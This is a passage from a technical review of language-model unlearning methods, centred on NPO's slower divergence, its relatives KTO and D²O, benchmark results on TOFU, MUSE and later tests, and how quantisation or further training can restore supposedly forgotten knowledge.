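| 100,000 | −10,005 | −76.0 | −9.92 |

The distance θ moves grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO, where each tenfold increase in steps adds a roughly constant amount, about 23 when β is 0.1 and 2.3 when β is 1. Gradient ascent takes θ to −105 in 1,000 steps, while NPO with β = 0.1 would need about 1.8 million.

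Zhang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for logistic regression, a classifier with two classes in which the probability of class 1 is σ(x·θ) for an input vector x and a parameter vector θ. They run gradient descent on each loss, using n forget examples and a step size of η. They measure how far the parameters have moved by the changes in the logits, x·θ, of the forget examples: square each change, add them up and take the square root. Call this distance D. After t steps,

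- under gradient ascent, D lies between C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n;
- under NPO, D lies between C₃√n log(1 + C₄ηt/n) and C₃√n log(1 + C₅ηt/n).

The C's are positive constants that depend on the sizes of the inputs and of the starting parameters, and for NPO also on β. The distance grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe NPO's divergence as exponentially slower: the number of steps NPO needs to cover the distance that gradient ascent covers in t steps grows exponentially with t.

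The proof follows the logit of each forget example separately. Let b be the change in the logit of an example from class 1, so that b starts at zero and becomes more negative as the model forgets. Under gradient ascent, each step is proportional to the factor 1 − p from the previous section, which never shrinks as the model forgets, so the total is linear in t. NPO multiplies the step by W, which shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(βb). Treating the steps as continuous gives a differential equation and its solution:

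db/dt = −c e^(βb), so b = −(1/β) log(1 + βct)

The actual steps do not follow this equation exactly. Zhang and colleagues bound them between the solutions of two equations of the same form with different values of c, and both solutions are logarithmic. The 1/β factor explains why a larger β leaves the model closer to where it started.

### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that there are no more forget examples than dimensions, and that no forget input is a linear combination of the others. Training can then change each example's logit without changing the rest. This is the mildest of the conditions, because a language model has far more parameters than a typical forget set has examples.

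A more demanding condition is that the forget inputs must be nearly orthogonal. The dot product of any two can be at most a constant divided by n, the number of forget examples, so two examples in a set of 400 may overlap only a tenth as much as two in a set of 40. Near-orthogonality lets the proof treat the examples one at a time, because an update for one barely affects the others. Real forget sets don't meet this condition. For example, TOFU's questions about any one author share a name, a biography and much of their wording.

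The setting also has no retain set or retain loss, and D measures only the effect on the forget examples. The theorem therefore bounds how far the model moves, but not how much that movement damages what the model should retain. If a retained input points in nearly the same direction as a forgotten one, its logit will fall by nearly the same amount, however slowly that happens.

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent with a constant step size, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran their TOFU experiments with AdamW and a decaying learning rate. AdamW rescales its steps, so if the adaptive weights of all examples fall together, the steps shrink less than the gradients do.

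Even when every assumption holds, NPO diverges, though only logarithmically. The loss has a lower bound of zero but no minimum, since reaching zero would take infinite logits. Garg and colleagues' argument about exploding weights would therefore also apply to NPO if training continued long enough to drive the answer's probability towards zero. NPO slows collapse enough that an ordinary training run may end first, but the model can still collapse if the run is long or β is small.

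Zhang and colleagues think that some divergence is probably unavoidable, since the purpose of unlearning is to undo earlier optimisation, and they object only to its speed under gradient ascent. The theorem supports that position, but in a much simpler setting than a language model. Whether the slowdown is enough in practice has to be tested by experiment. On TOFU, their NPO runs reached a stable forget quality, whereas gradient ascent collapsed.

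### Two closely related losses

Two other groups arrived at similar formulas at about the same time while working on alignment, the task of making a model's answers helpful and harmless. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to learn from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, because such labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. For an undesirable answer with log-ratio R, the KTO loss is

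λ × σ(β(R − z₀))

where λ is a weight for undesirable answers and z₀ is the reference point, the KL divergence of the current model from the reference model.

One difference from NPO is z₀, which rises as the model drifts away from the reference model. As z₀ rises, the updates on undesirable answers get smaller, even for an answer that the model has not yet forgotten. In NPO, the weight on an example does not depend on how far the model has drifted overall. Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling many answers at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. They set it to zero in some cases, such as when the model has already trained on the same desirable answers.

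KTO also uses the sigmoid itself, whereas NPO uses its logarithm, so KTO's loss is bounded above as well as below and its gradient vanishes at both extremes. If an undesirable answer became far more likely than under the reference model, NPO would give it a weight of nearly 2, while KTO would give it a weight near zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful when labels are noisy, because an example that the model persistently fails to fit may be mislabelled. The difference matters less in unlearning, where log-ratios start at zero and fall.

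KTO normally trains on both desirable and undesirable answers, whereas NPO uses only undesirable ones. In one experiment with Llama-7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable answers, leaving one for every ten undesirable answers, and KTO still outperformed DPO. They also tested the other two changes that lead from KTO towards NPO, separately, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing z₀ lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, by 4.0 points, and replacing the sigmoid with its logarithm lowered it by 11.0. Those runs included desirable answers and were meant to improve responses in general, so they are weak evidence about which loss is better for forgetting.

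When Zhang and colleagues compared NPO with KTO, they did not use the original loss. Their version keeps the logarithm and subtracts a reference point, β times the KL divergence, inside it:

(2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + e^(βR − βz₀))

When z₀ is zero, this is exactly NPO. When β is 0.1, R is −10 and z₀ is 10, the weight is 0.24, compared with 0.54 for NPO. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the reference point and does not test the choice between the sigmoid and its logarithm.

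The second related method, from *Negating Negatives* (2024), came even closer to NPO and was published a month before it. Duan, Yi and colleagues wanted to align a model using only examples of harmful answers, because the "preferred" answers in existing datasets are often harmful too. They considered removing the preferred answer from DPO, which gives log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β), the NPO loss without the factor 2/β. They rejected this loss, arguing that it leads to "catastrophic unlearning", the same failure that NPO was designed to prevent.

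The two judgements conflict less than they seem to. Duan and colleagues base theirs on the general danger of training only to lower the probability of bad answers, and they do not account for the adaptive weight. The theorem shows, in its simple setting, that this weight slows the damage. But the weight does not provide any behaviour for the model to preserve, which is what Duan and colleagues set out to add.

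Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), puts the model's own answers in the empty place. For each prompt, the model generates K answers, 11 in their experiments, and the loss is

−log σ(β × average log-ratio of the K generated answers − α × log-ratio of the harmful answer)

where α is a second scaling parameter, which they set to 0.1 along with β. In the general form, the two log-ratios can use different reference models, but for efficiency they used the original model, Alpaca-7B, for both. Training lowers the probability of the harmful answer and also raises the probability of text that the model already tends to write, which counteracts the drift. Averaging over several answers limits the influence of any single generated answer that happens to be harmful itself.

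D²O is thus closer to DPO than NPO is, since it keeps both sides of the comparison, though people need to label only one of them. Generating new answers for the other side during training takes more computation. It also makes D²O less suitable for some forget sets. If a model has memorised a private address, its answers to a question about that address may well contain it, and D²O would then reinforce the text it is supposed to remove. NPO avoids this risk because it never trains the model towards any answer.

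## What tests of NPO found

The theorem about NPO's slower drift does not involve a retain set, so it cannot show that slower drift leaves a better model. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether it does on a small artificial problem, where retraining takes almost no time, so they could measure directly how far each unlearned model was from the retrained one. They then moved on to a language model and TOFU.

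### A synthetic classification task

The data consists of 200 forget points and 1,000 retain points, each with 16 coordinates that vary around a centre with a standard deviation of 1. The centre is α in every coordinate for the forget points and −α for the retain points. When α = 1, the two centres are eight standard deviations apart, so the two sets barely overlap. When α = 0, the forget and retain inputs come from the same distribution.

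Each point also has a random label, 0 or 1, whose probability depends on the point's position. Let s be one quarter of the sum of the point's coordinates, measured from the centre of its set. A forget point has label 1 with probability σ(s + 1), and a retain point has label 1 with probability σ(−s − 1). On average, about 70% of forget points and 30% of retain points have label 1.

The model passes each input through 128 fixed random features and learns only the weights that combine them, which makes it slightly more flexible than the logistic regression in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues trained it on all 1,200 points to get the original model and on the retain points alone to get the retrained model. They ran 2,000 steps of unlearning with each of several losses. Their *forget distance* is the KL divergence of the retrained model's predictions from the unlearned model's, averaged over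 the forget points. The *retain distance* is the same average over the retain points, and perfect unlearning would bring both distances to zero.

With α = 1, the original model has a forget distance of 1.70 and a retain distance of 0.02. Gradient ascent and NPO, with or without a retain loss, brought the forget distance below 0.005 within 1,200 steps, as did DPO with a random label as the preferred answer. Ordinary training on random labels was the only method tested that did not.

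The methods differed in their effect on the retain points. The retain distance diverged under gradient ascent, even with a retain loss. It rose slowly and levelled off under NPO or DPO with a retain loss. NPO with a retain loss gave the best trade-off between the two distances, and plain NPO gave a better one than plain gradient ascent. The theorem gives reason to expect these results, and widely separated inputs are a favourable setting for it.

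With α = 0, the forget and retain distances are equal apart from sampling error, because each depends only on the inputs. NPO with a retain loss again ended closest to the retrained model. This doesn't show that NPO copes well when the forget set resembles the retain set, because the labels still differ in a way that helps NPO. The two labelling rules are exact opposites, since σ(−s − 1) = 1 − σ(s + 1). At s = 0, for instance, a forget point has label 1 and a retain point has label 0, each with probability 0.73.

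Making the forget labels less likely therefore makes the usual retain labels more likely, so forgetting initially pushes the model in the same direction as the retain set would. It can still go too far, because the retrained model is not certain of the labels either. The α = 0 experiment covers forget and retain sets that share inputs, but it doesn't test what happens when they share knowledge, as two biographies of novelists do. Both contain facts about how novelists live and how biographies read, so a model that unlearns one may lose something it needs for the other.

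NPO's results also depend on its settings. Zhang and colleagues chose β by grid search, and the best values for NPO were 1 when α = 1 and 10 when α = 0, far above the 0.1 common for language models. At β = 10, the adaptive weight falls to one half once a label has lost about a tenth of its probability, so each point stops having much influence on training early. Both this search and finding the best moment to stop gradient ascent require a retrained model.

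### TOFU

For the TOFU experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran unlearning on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs and averaged the results over five runs. They compared NPO with gradient ascent, DPO using "I don't know" as the preferred answer, ordinary training on "I don't know", and their version of KTO. They also tested most of these methods with an added retain loss or a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model on the retain set.

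The table shows which methods reached a forget quality above 0.05. The benchmark's own tasks have forget sets of up to 10% of the data, and Zhang and colleagues built the larger tasks by moving more authors into the forget set.

| Share to forget | Authors | Methods with forget quality above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | NPO variants and some others |
| 5% | 10 | NPO variants only |
| 10% | 20 | NPO with a retain loss was the only one that also kept good utility |
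| 20% and 30% | 40 and 60 | NPO with a retain loss only |
| 50% | 100 | None with equal weights; NPO with a retain coefficient of 5 |
| 90% | 180 | NPO with a retain coefficient of 12 |

NPO's result was a large advance in 2024, because every older method failed the 10% task. KTO also failed the 5% and 10% tasks. The version of KTO tested was NPO with a reference point added, so the reference point brought no benefit.

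Scoring each method at its best epoch helps gradient ascent more than it helps NPO, because NPO's forget quality reached a plateau after several epochs and stayed there. A developer using NPO on TOFU would therefore have had much less need to guess when to stop training.

The results beyond 10% need more care. With equal weights on the two losses, NPO's forget quality on the 50% task was only about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues then tuned the retain coefficient, and with values of 5 and 12 the 50% and 90% tasks both passed, with model utility above 0.55. (How the retain weight affects forgetting in general is a separate question, which they also studied.)

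The forget quality scores for these larger tasks use a random sample of at most 300 questions from the standard 10% forget set. The 90% result therefore covers at most 300 of the 3,600 questions the model was meant to forget. One advantage of this cap is that the test does not become stricter as the forget set grows. By the approximation 2 exp(−nD²), a score of 0.05 on 300 questions corresponds to a gap of about 0.11 between the two distributions of truth ratios.

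Model utility is also easier to preserve in the 90% task than it may seem. Only 20 authors remain in the retain set, and TOFU measures utility partly on those authors' 400 questions. The retain loss, which has a weight of 12, therefore trains the model on the same questions that produce three of the nine utility scores. The other six scores, which cover real authors and world facts, are more independent of this training.

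The outputs differed as much as the scores. Gradient ascent produced its usual gibberish, and models trained to answer "I don't know" often gave that answer to commonsense questions too. NPO with a retain loss produced fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, in much the same form as the true ones, and still answered other questions correctly, much as a retrained model does. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns while the NPO loss removes the facts. If they are right, the retain loss contributes at least as much to the fluency as NPO does.

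### MUSE

Lee and colleagues tested NPO in the same year on real text, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They kept β at 0.1 and ran NPO alone, with a retain loss, and with a KL penalty on the retain set. The table gives the models' scores for copying passages from the forget set, answering questions about it, and answering questions about the retain set. The first two scores should be close to the retrained model's, and the third should be high.

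| Model | News: copying | News: forgotten facts | News: retained facts | Books: copying | Books: forgotten facts | Books: retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
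| NPO + retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

Without the retain set, NPO collapsed as completely as gradient ascent did. Lee and colleagues ended each run after the first epoch in which the score for retained facts fell below the retrained model's, so on the news articles plain NPO must have dropped from at least 55 to zero within a single epoch. The plateau that Zhang and colleagues saw on TOFU is therefore not a general property of the loss.

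The size of the forget set may be part of the reason. The news forget set has 0.8 million tokens, several times as many as TOFU's. When Lee and colleagues enlarged it to 3.3 million, the unlearned models kept less of what they were meant to retain. When the larger set was split into four successive requests, performance still tended to fall with each one. Jang and colleagues had avoided most of the damage by unlearning 128 short passages in four groups, but this apparently does not work for millions of tokens.

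With a retain loss, NPO kept more utility than GradDiff on both datasets, which supports Zhang and colleagues' basic comparison. The paper's text says that this version of NPO lost all utility, but its table gives the scores of 40.5 and 22.8 shown above. On the news articles, the model almost stopped copying passages but still scored 54.6 on questions about their content, much closer to the original model's 63.9 than to the retrained model's 33.1. On the Harry Potter books, it scored zero on both tests of forgetting but also lost about two thirds of its score on the facts it was supposed to keep.

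The KL penalty preserved more of the retained facts and, on the books, brought both forgetting scores fairly close to the retrained model's. It did little for privacy on the news articles, where the leakage score was −95.8, compared with −99.8 before unlearning. The retain loss erred in the opposite direction, with a score of +105.8. Since the membership attack has an AUC of 0.47 on the retrained model, this score corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, which means an attacker could identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly from their abnormally high loss.

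### Comparisons from 2026

A baseline's score depends on who implemented and tuned it. Dorna and colleagues built OpenUnlearning partly to address this problem. It collects methods and benchmarks in one code library, so researchers can use its version of NPO instead of writing their own. The 2025 paper that introduced the library compares eight methods on ten metrics.

To test their own method, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) held side effects constant in *RepSelect*, ending every run once the original model's KL divergence from the unlearned one exceeded 0.01 on ordinary Wikipedia text. Within that limit, NPO barely lowered the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to hazardous biology answers.

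They also measured how often the forgotten behaviour appeared when the prompt contained five related examples. The table gives scores for hazardous biology and for harmful answers about animal abuse, where lower is better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: biology | Llama-3.1-8B: animal abuse | Qwen3.5-9B: biology | Qwen3.5-9B: animal abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.517 | 0.200 | 0.163 | 0.144 |
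| NPO | 0.511 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| GradDiff | 0.394 | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.036 |
| RepSelect | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GradDiff did better than NPO in all four columns, reversing the order found on TOFU and MUSE. The limit on side effects plausibly explains this. A run that ends long before collapse gains little from a loss designed to delay collapse, and it may do worse because the adaptive weight also slows forgetting. The comparison is limited because Sondej and colleagues were promoting a competing method, allowed only five tuning trials per method for this test, and set a strict limit of 0.01. Still, it is a reason not to assume that NPO beats a carefully stopped GradDiff run.

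Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested whether a model that can no longer state a fact can still use it. For example, a model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is on. They built six kinds of question that test for a fact indirectly, using existing question sets about real-world facts and the Harry Potter books. They then used six methods to unlearn the facts from three models, tuning each method separately for each model.

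Their main score is the percentage of the original accuracy that unlearning removes. They call it forget quality, but it is unrelated to TOFU's p-value of the same name and doesn't use a retrained model. These are the scores for NPO.

| Question type | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 71.9 | 28.4 | 58.9 |
| Chain of two facts | 60.6 | 25.3 | 65.9 |
| General rule applied to a case | 63.0 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
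| Same thing under another name | 59.9 | 24.1 | 50.0 |
| Property that two things share | 44.3 | 33.2 | 66.1 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 26.8 | 51.9 | 41.8 |
| Elimination of alternatives | 31.4 | 4.7 | 15.9 |

On direct questions, NPO practically tied with gradient ascent for first place on the Llama model. It came fifth of the six methods on Qwen3-14B and third on Qwen3-32B. No method was best on all three models. Gradient ascent scored 72.0 on Llama but only 17.6 on Qwen3-32B, where NPO did far better. NPO therefore remains a reasonable baseline in 2026, but it no longer has the clear lead it had on TOFU in 2024.

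Elimination questions were the hardest for NPO to suppress on two of the models and nearly the hardest on the third. A typical one states that the minister was one of several people, rules out the others, and asks who is left. These questions may contain much of the information needed to answer them, so a retrained model might also do well on them. That explanation applies less easily to questions that require a chain of facts. On Llama, NPO reduced accuracy less on chains than on direct questions, although on Qwen3-32B it reduced accuracy more on chains.

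### Whether the knowledge is gone

A low score after unlearning can mean that the model no longer contains the information, or that the information is still there but no longer reaches the output. One way to find out which is to alter the model's weights without giving it any new information. Quantisation, usually used to save memory, does this by rounding each weight to the nearest of a small number of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits. With 4 bits per weight, there are only 16 possible values.

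Qian and colleagues quantised their unlearned models to 4 bits and repeated the direct questions that the models had stopped answering correctly. In the models unlearned with NPO, quantisation restored 82% of the lost answers on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and 87% on Qwen3-32B. The rates for indirect questions were similar, between 80% and 87%. Of the six methods, NPO had the highest rate for direct questions on both Qwen models and the second highest on Llama, behind gradient ascent at 86%.

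Small weight changes would explain this. If the rounded values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. When most of the changes are this small, the quantised model is nearly the same as a quantised copy of the original. The small changes that help NPO avoid collapse may therefore also make its effects easy to lose. Larger changes would survive the rounding but would be more likely to damage the model.

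Rounding adds no facts, so the answers that returned must depend on information that was still in the weights. Two other tests by Qian and colleagues are less conclusive. When they sampled five answers per question and accepted any correct one, NPO's recovery rate on direct questions was 30% to 49%, but some of those answers could be lucky guesses. A prompt-based attack recovered 25% to 34%.

Further training is a more powerful probe. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) use it in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, first released in 2025, to classify unlearning in two ways. They call forgetting *catastrophic* if accuracy falls sharply on the retain set as well as the forget set, and *reversible* if brief further training restores accuracy on the forget set. This training uses no more examples than the forget set contains. The goal is forgetting that is neither catastrophic nor reversible.

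Researchers applied six methods to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, using scientific abstracts and computer code as data. They submitted unlearning requests one after another, varying the number of requests and the learning rate. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The table shows both accuracies, forget set first, after unlearning and then after further training on the forget set.

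| Learning rate | Requests | Gradient ascent: unlearned | Gradient ascent: after training | NPO: unlearned | NPO: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8 / 14.4 | 80.8 / 65.2 | 78.3 / 64.1 | 81.2 / 65.5 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 51.0 / 52.3 | 82.7 / 65.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3 / 36.1 | 70.5 / 58.7 | 71.6 / 59.4 | 71.2 / 59.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 37.8 / 37.9 | 57.0 / 45.6 |

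At the two lower learning rates, gradient ascent looked like a typical case of collapse, but the model recovered almost completely. Only the highest learning rate combined with 100 requests ruined it permanently. NPO did less damage in every setting, and the model kept some ability even in the harshest one. In all four settings, however, the NPO model either changed little or lost accuracy on both the forget and retain sets.

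Xu and colleagues describe NPO's result with six requests as mild and easily reversed. The loss was small, but their own figures don't show it being reversed, since forget-set accuracy was 71.6% before the extra training and 71.2% after it.

To see what distinguishes the two kinds of collapse, researchers compared the model's activations before and after unlearning. At each layer, they found the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most (the top two principal components). They measured how far the average activation had moved in the plane defined by these directions, then averaged that distance over the layers. They report this measure for gradient ascent.

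At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the distance on forget-set inputs was 11.5 after 100 requests, and further training reduced it to 1.4. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it was 133, and further training reduced it only to 105. Judged by accuracy alone, both models had looked ruined. Xu and colleagues explain the reversible case by noting that a small change near the output can disrupt token probabilities while leaving the deeper layers largely intact. A model that has collapsed into gibberish may therefore still contain the private address or hazardous fact it was supposed to lose.

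One objection to these tests is that further training on the forget set teaches the forgotten material again. Some of the recovery must be new learning, because in several cases, including NPO's 82.7%, the final accuracy was higher than the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have strengthened the relevant features, but further training on the same text would be a simpler explanation. The right baseline would be how quickly a retrained model improves when given the same examples.

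Training on retain-set examples or unrelated text gives a cleaner test, and Xu and colleagues found that recovery was slower with these data. They came closest to lasting, selective forgetting with a form of GradDiff that updates only the most influential parameters. After 50 unlearning requests, forget-set accuracy was 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. However, retain-set accuracy had also fallen considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%.

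Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the objection more directly in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on 80% of them, and test it on the other 20%, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. If the model recovers this 20%, it probably did not learn it from the retraining. The paper cites earlier work by Deeb and Roger in which such tests recovered more than 88% of the knowledge.

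In one of their own experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 57.6% of cybersecurity questions correctly. Representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activations towards a random target, reduced this to 28.7%, not far above chance. Training on the other facts then brought accuracy on the held-out ones back to 54.6%. This experiment tested RMU rather than NPO, but Xiao and colleagues found the same internal pattern for several unlearning losses. Most of the change occurs along the principal components with the highest variance, which further training also restores first.

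Their analysis treats the network as approximately linear. It gives the share of the change along a component that T steps of further training undo as roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. Suppose cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component. Further training then undoes about 95% of the change along it. For a component with one hundredth of the variance, cσ²T is 0.03, and the same training undoes only about 3%.

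Sondej and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis and designed RepSelect to avoid the dominant directions. They tested it on three models and five datasets, fine-tuning each unlearned model on related examples that excluded the test questions. After this fine-tuning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five older methods, including NPO, in all 15 combinations. Recovery is therefore not inevitable when a finished model is unlearned, though other groups have yet to reproduce this result.

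Sondej and colleagues left TOFU and MUSE out of their experiments because both benchmarks test the removal of knowledge added by late fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from pre-training. If so, even a robust result for NPO on TOFU would be little evidence that it can remove a fact learned during pre-training.

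## Why similar forget and retain data cause damage

NPO slows the drift that ruins a model under gradient ascent, but slow drift still does harm if it goes in the wrong direction. The direction depends on what the forget and retain sets have in common. Their *entanglement* is the degree to which they share statistics, internal representations or gradient directions.

### The effect of one step

Let g_f be the gradient of the average cross-entropy loss on the forget set, and g_r the same gradient on the retain set. Each is a list with one number per parameter. A gradient-ascent step of size η adds ηg_f to the parameters. A small step changes any loss by roughly the dot product of the step and that loss's gradient:

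change in forget loss ≈ η × g_f·g_f

change in retain loss ≈ η × g_f·g_r

*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *Confess What You Know* (2026) both start from this approximation. In this approximation, the forget loss rises unless its gradient is zero, and the retain loss rises when the two gradients point in similar directions. If g_f is (2, 1), g_r is (1, 1) and η is 0.01, the forget loss rises by 0.05 and the retain loss by 0.03, so the retain loss rises 0.6 times as much as the forget loss. If g_r is (1, −2) instead, the dot product is zero and the retain loss does not change.

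This interference is sometimes useful. *Confess What You Know* uses the same dot product to study whether unlearning some leaked examples also removes leaked examples missing from the unlearning request. A developer who wants the model to forget an address in every phrasing needs unlearning to spread in this way, through the same mechanism that damages retained facts.

For a single forget example, NPO multiplies the step by the adaptive weight W, which scales both changes equally. With W at 0.5, the forget loss in the example above rises by 0.025 and the retain loss by 0.015, so the retain loss still rises 0.6 times as much as the forget loss. If the steps are small and the training objective has no retain term, NPO moves the parameters along the same path as gradient ascent, only more slowly. The two methods have therefore done equal damage by the time they have forgotten the example equally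 well.

With several forget examples, NPO weights each one separately, which changes their relative contributions to the update. For example, if two examples, A and B, have gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the dot product with g_r is 0 for A and 0.8 for B, then gradient ascent raises retain loss by 0.8 for each unit of average forgetting. If the model forgets A first, so that A's weight falls to 0.2 while B's is still 1, the increase per unit is 1.33. If it forgets B first, with the weights reversed, the increase is 0.27.

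The gradient formula alone does not determine which case is more common. A retain loss makes the first case more likely because it keeps restoring the answers that retained knowledge supports. Those answers are slow to become unlikely, so NPO keeps giving high weights to the examples that do the most damage.

The dot product also changes during unlearning. If the original training fully minimised the average loss over all the data, with no other term in the loss, the forget and retain gradients cancel, so g_r points directly away from g_f. The first ascent step then slightly lowers the average retain loss, though it may raise the loss on particular examples. Further steps in the same direction eventually raise the average retain loss, because it curves upwards. Chen and colleagues found that the dot product grew as unlearning progressed. A dot product measured before unlearning is therefore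 a poor guide to the damage at the end of a long run.

### When a better step exists

A positive dot product means that a step along g_f does damage, but another step might not. Chen and colleagues look for the step of limited length that raises the retain loss least while raising the forget loss by a required amount. Let q be that amount as a share of the largest increase a step of that length could produce. To a first approximation, damage is unavoidable only if the cosine of the angle between g_f and g_r is greater than

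√(1 − q²)

If q is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.87, which is exceeded only when the angle is less than about 30 degrees. Gradient ascent steps along g_f, so q is 1, the threshold is zero, and any positive dot product causes damage. NPO has the same problem on a single example because it steps in the same direction. For a wide range of angles, then, the damage comes from choosing the steepest direction for forgetting, and a less direct step could avoid it.

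Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They varied the similarity by changing the forget set from one whole class to a random mixture of all ten. The dot product rose almost in proportion to the share of mixed images, with correlations of 0.99 in both versions of their method. The more similar the forget and retain sets were, the less any method could improve one objective without hurting the other. They compared their method with five others, including gradient ascent and GradDiff but not NPO.

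They also unlearned TOFU data from Llama-2-7B-chat, with and without paraphrases of the forget set in the retain set. The paraphrases raised the average dot product of the forget and retain gradients from 0.00040 to 0.00061. Both gradients were limited to a length of 1, so even the higher value is far below the maximum of 1. But a few examples can still overlap strongly when the average over whole sets is low, and those are most at risk.

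### Random forget sets

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that ascent often aims at the wrong result. Their first argument concerns a forget set drawn at random from the training data. The retrained model has never seen those examples, so for that model they are no different from test examples. Its accuracy on the two should therefore be similar. The probability that they differ by at least ε is at most

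2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the number of forget examples. For 200 examples and a difference of 10 percentage points, this is 2 exp(−4), or about 0.037. For 40 examples the bound is 0.90, which is almost no guarantee, and for 400 it is 0.0007.

Suppose an image classifier scores 99% on its training images and 90% on new ones. If some training images are deleted at random, a model retrained without them should score about 90% on them, so correct unlearning lowers the score on those images by only about nine points. Gradient ascent keeps lowering it past that point, and a model that gets most of the deleted images wrong is very different from the retrained one. The lemma from Mavrothalassitis and colleagues does not establish their further claim that lowering the score on the deleted images inevitably harms test performance. A flexible model could learn to fail on only the 200 deleted images,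 though it would still not match the retrained model.

The argument only partly applies to language models. TOFU's forget sets cover whole authors, so the closest equivalent of a test set is a group of invented authors the model has never seen. A retrained model cannot predict where such an author was born, so it should do badly on those questions, and lowering the probability of the forgotten answers is correct up to a point. The lemma matters more for anything the model could have learned from the retained data, such as grammar, common phrases, widely reported facts and general reasoning skills. A method that lowers the probability of the whole answer also suppresses these.

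### Moving in the wrong direction

The second argument in *Ascent Fails to Forget* concerns GradDiff-style training, which the paper calls descent-ascent. It uses a form of logistic regression with an exponential loss. Each example tests a single rule, and its loss is e^(−w), where w is the model's coefficient for that rule. A penalty of (λ/2)w² keeps w finite. (Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the weight of the retain loss.)

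Let |D|, |R| and |F| be the sizes of the full, retain and forget sets. |R_j| is the number of retain examples that follow rule j, and α|R_j| is the number of forget examples that follow it. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives an equation of the form

w = c e^(−w)

whose solution is known as the Lambert function of c. The value of c depends on the training method:

- original training: c = (1 + α)|R_j| / (λ|D|)
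- retraining: c = |R_j| / (λ|R|)
- descent-ascent: c = (1 − α|R|/|F|)|R_j| / (λ|R|)

Suppose there are 50 retain examples and 50 forget examples, and the rule holds for 10 of the first and 5 of the second. Then α is 0.5. With λ at 0.1, the results are:

| Model | c | Coefficient w |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.726 |
| Retrained | 2.0 | 0.853 |
| Descent-ascent | 1.0 | 0.567 |

Retraining strengthens the rule, because 20% of the retain examples follow it, compared with 15% of all the examples. Descent-ascent weakens the rule by treating the five forgotten examples as evidence against it. The coefficient starts 0.127 from the retrained value and ends 0.286 away. Stopping early cannot help, because the coefficient moves in the wrong direction from the first step, so the developer would do better to leave the model unchanged.

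This result requires α to lie between |F|²/(|R|(|F| + |D|)) and |F|/|R|, which here are 1/3 and 1. The paper's main text mentions only the upper limit, but the proof needs both. Below 1/3, descent-ascent moves the coefficient in the right direction. At exactly 1, the rule is equally common in both sets, so retraining leaves the coefficient unchanged, while descent-ascent reduces it to zero. The setting is also very simple, because examples that follow different rules do not interact and the two losses have equal weight. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues extend the analysis to partly overlapping rules and find the harmful range numerically.

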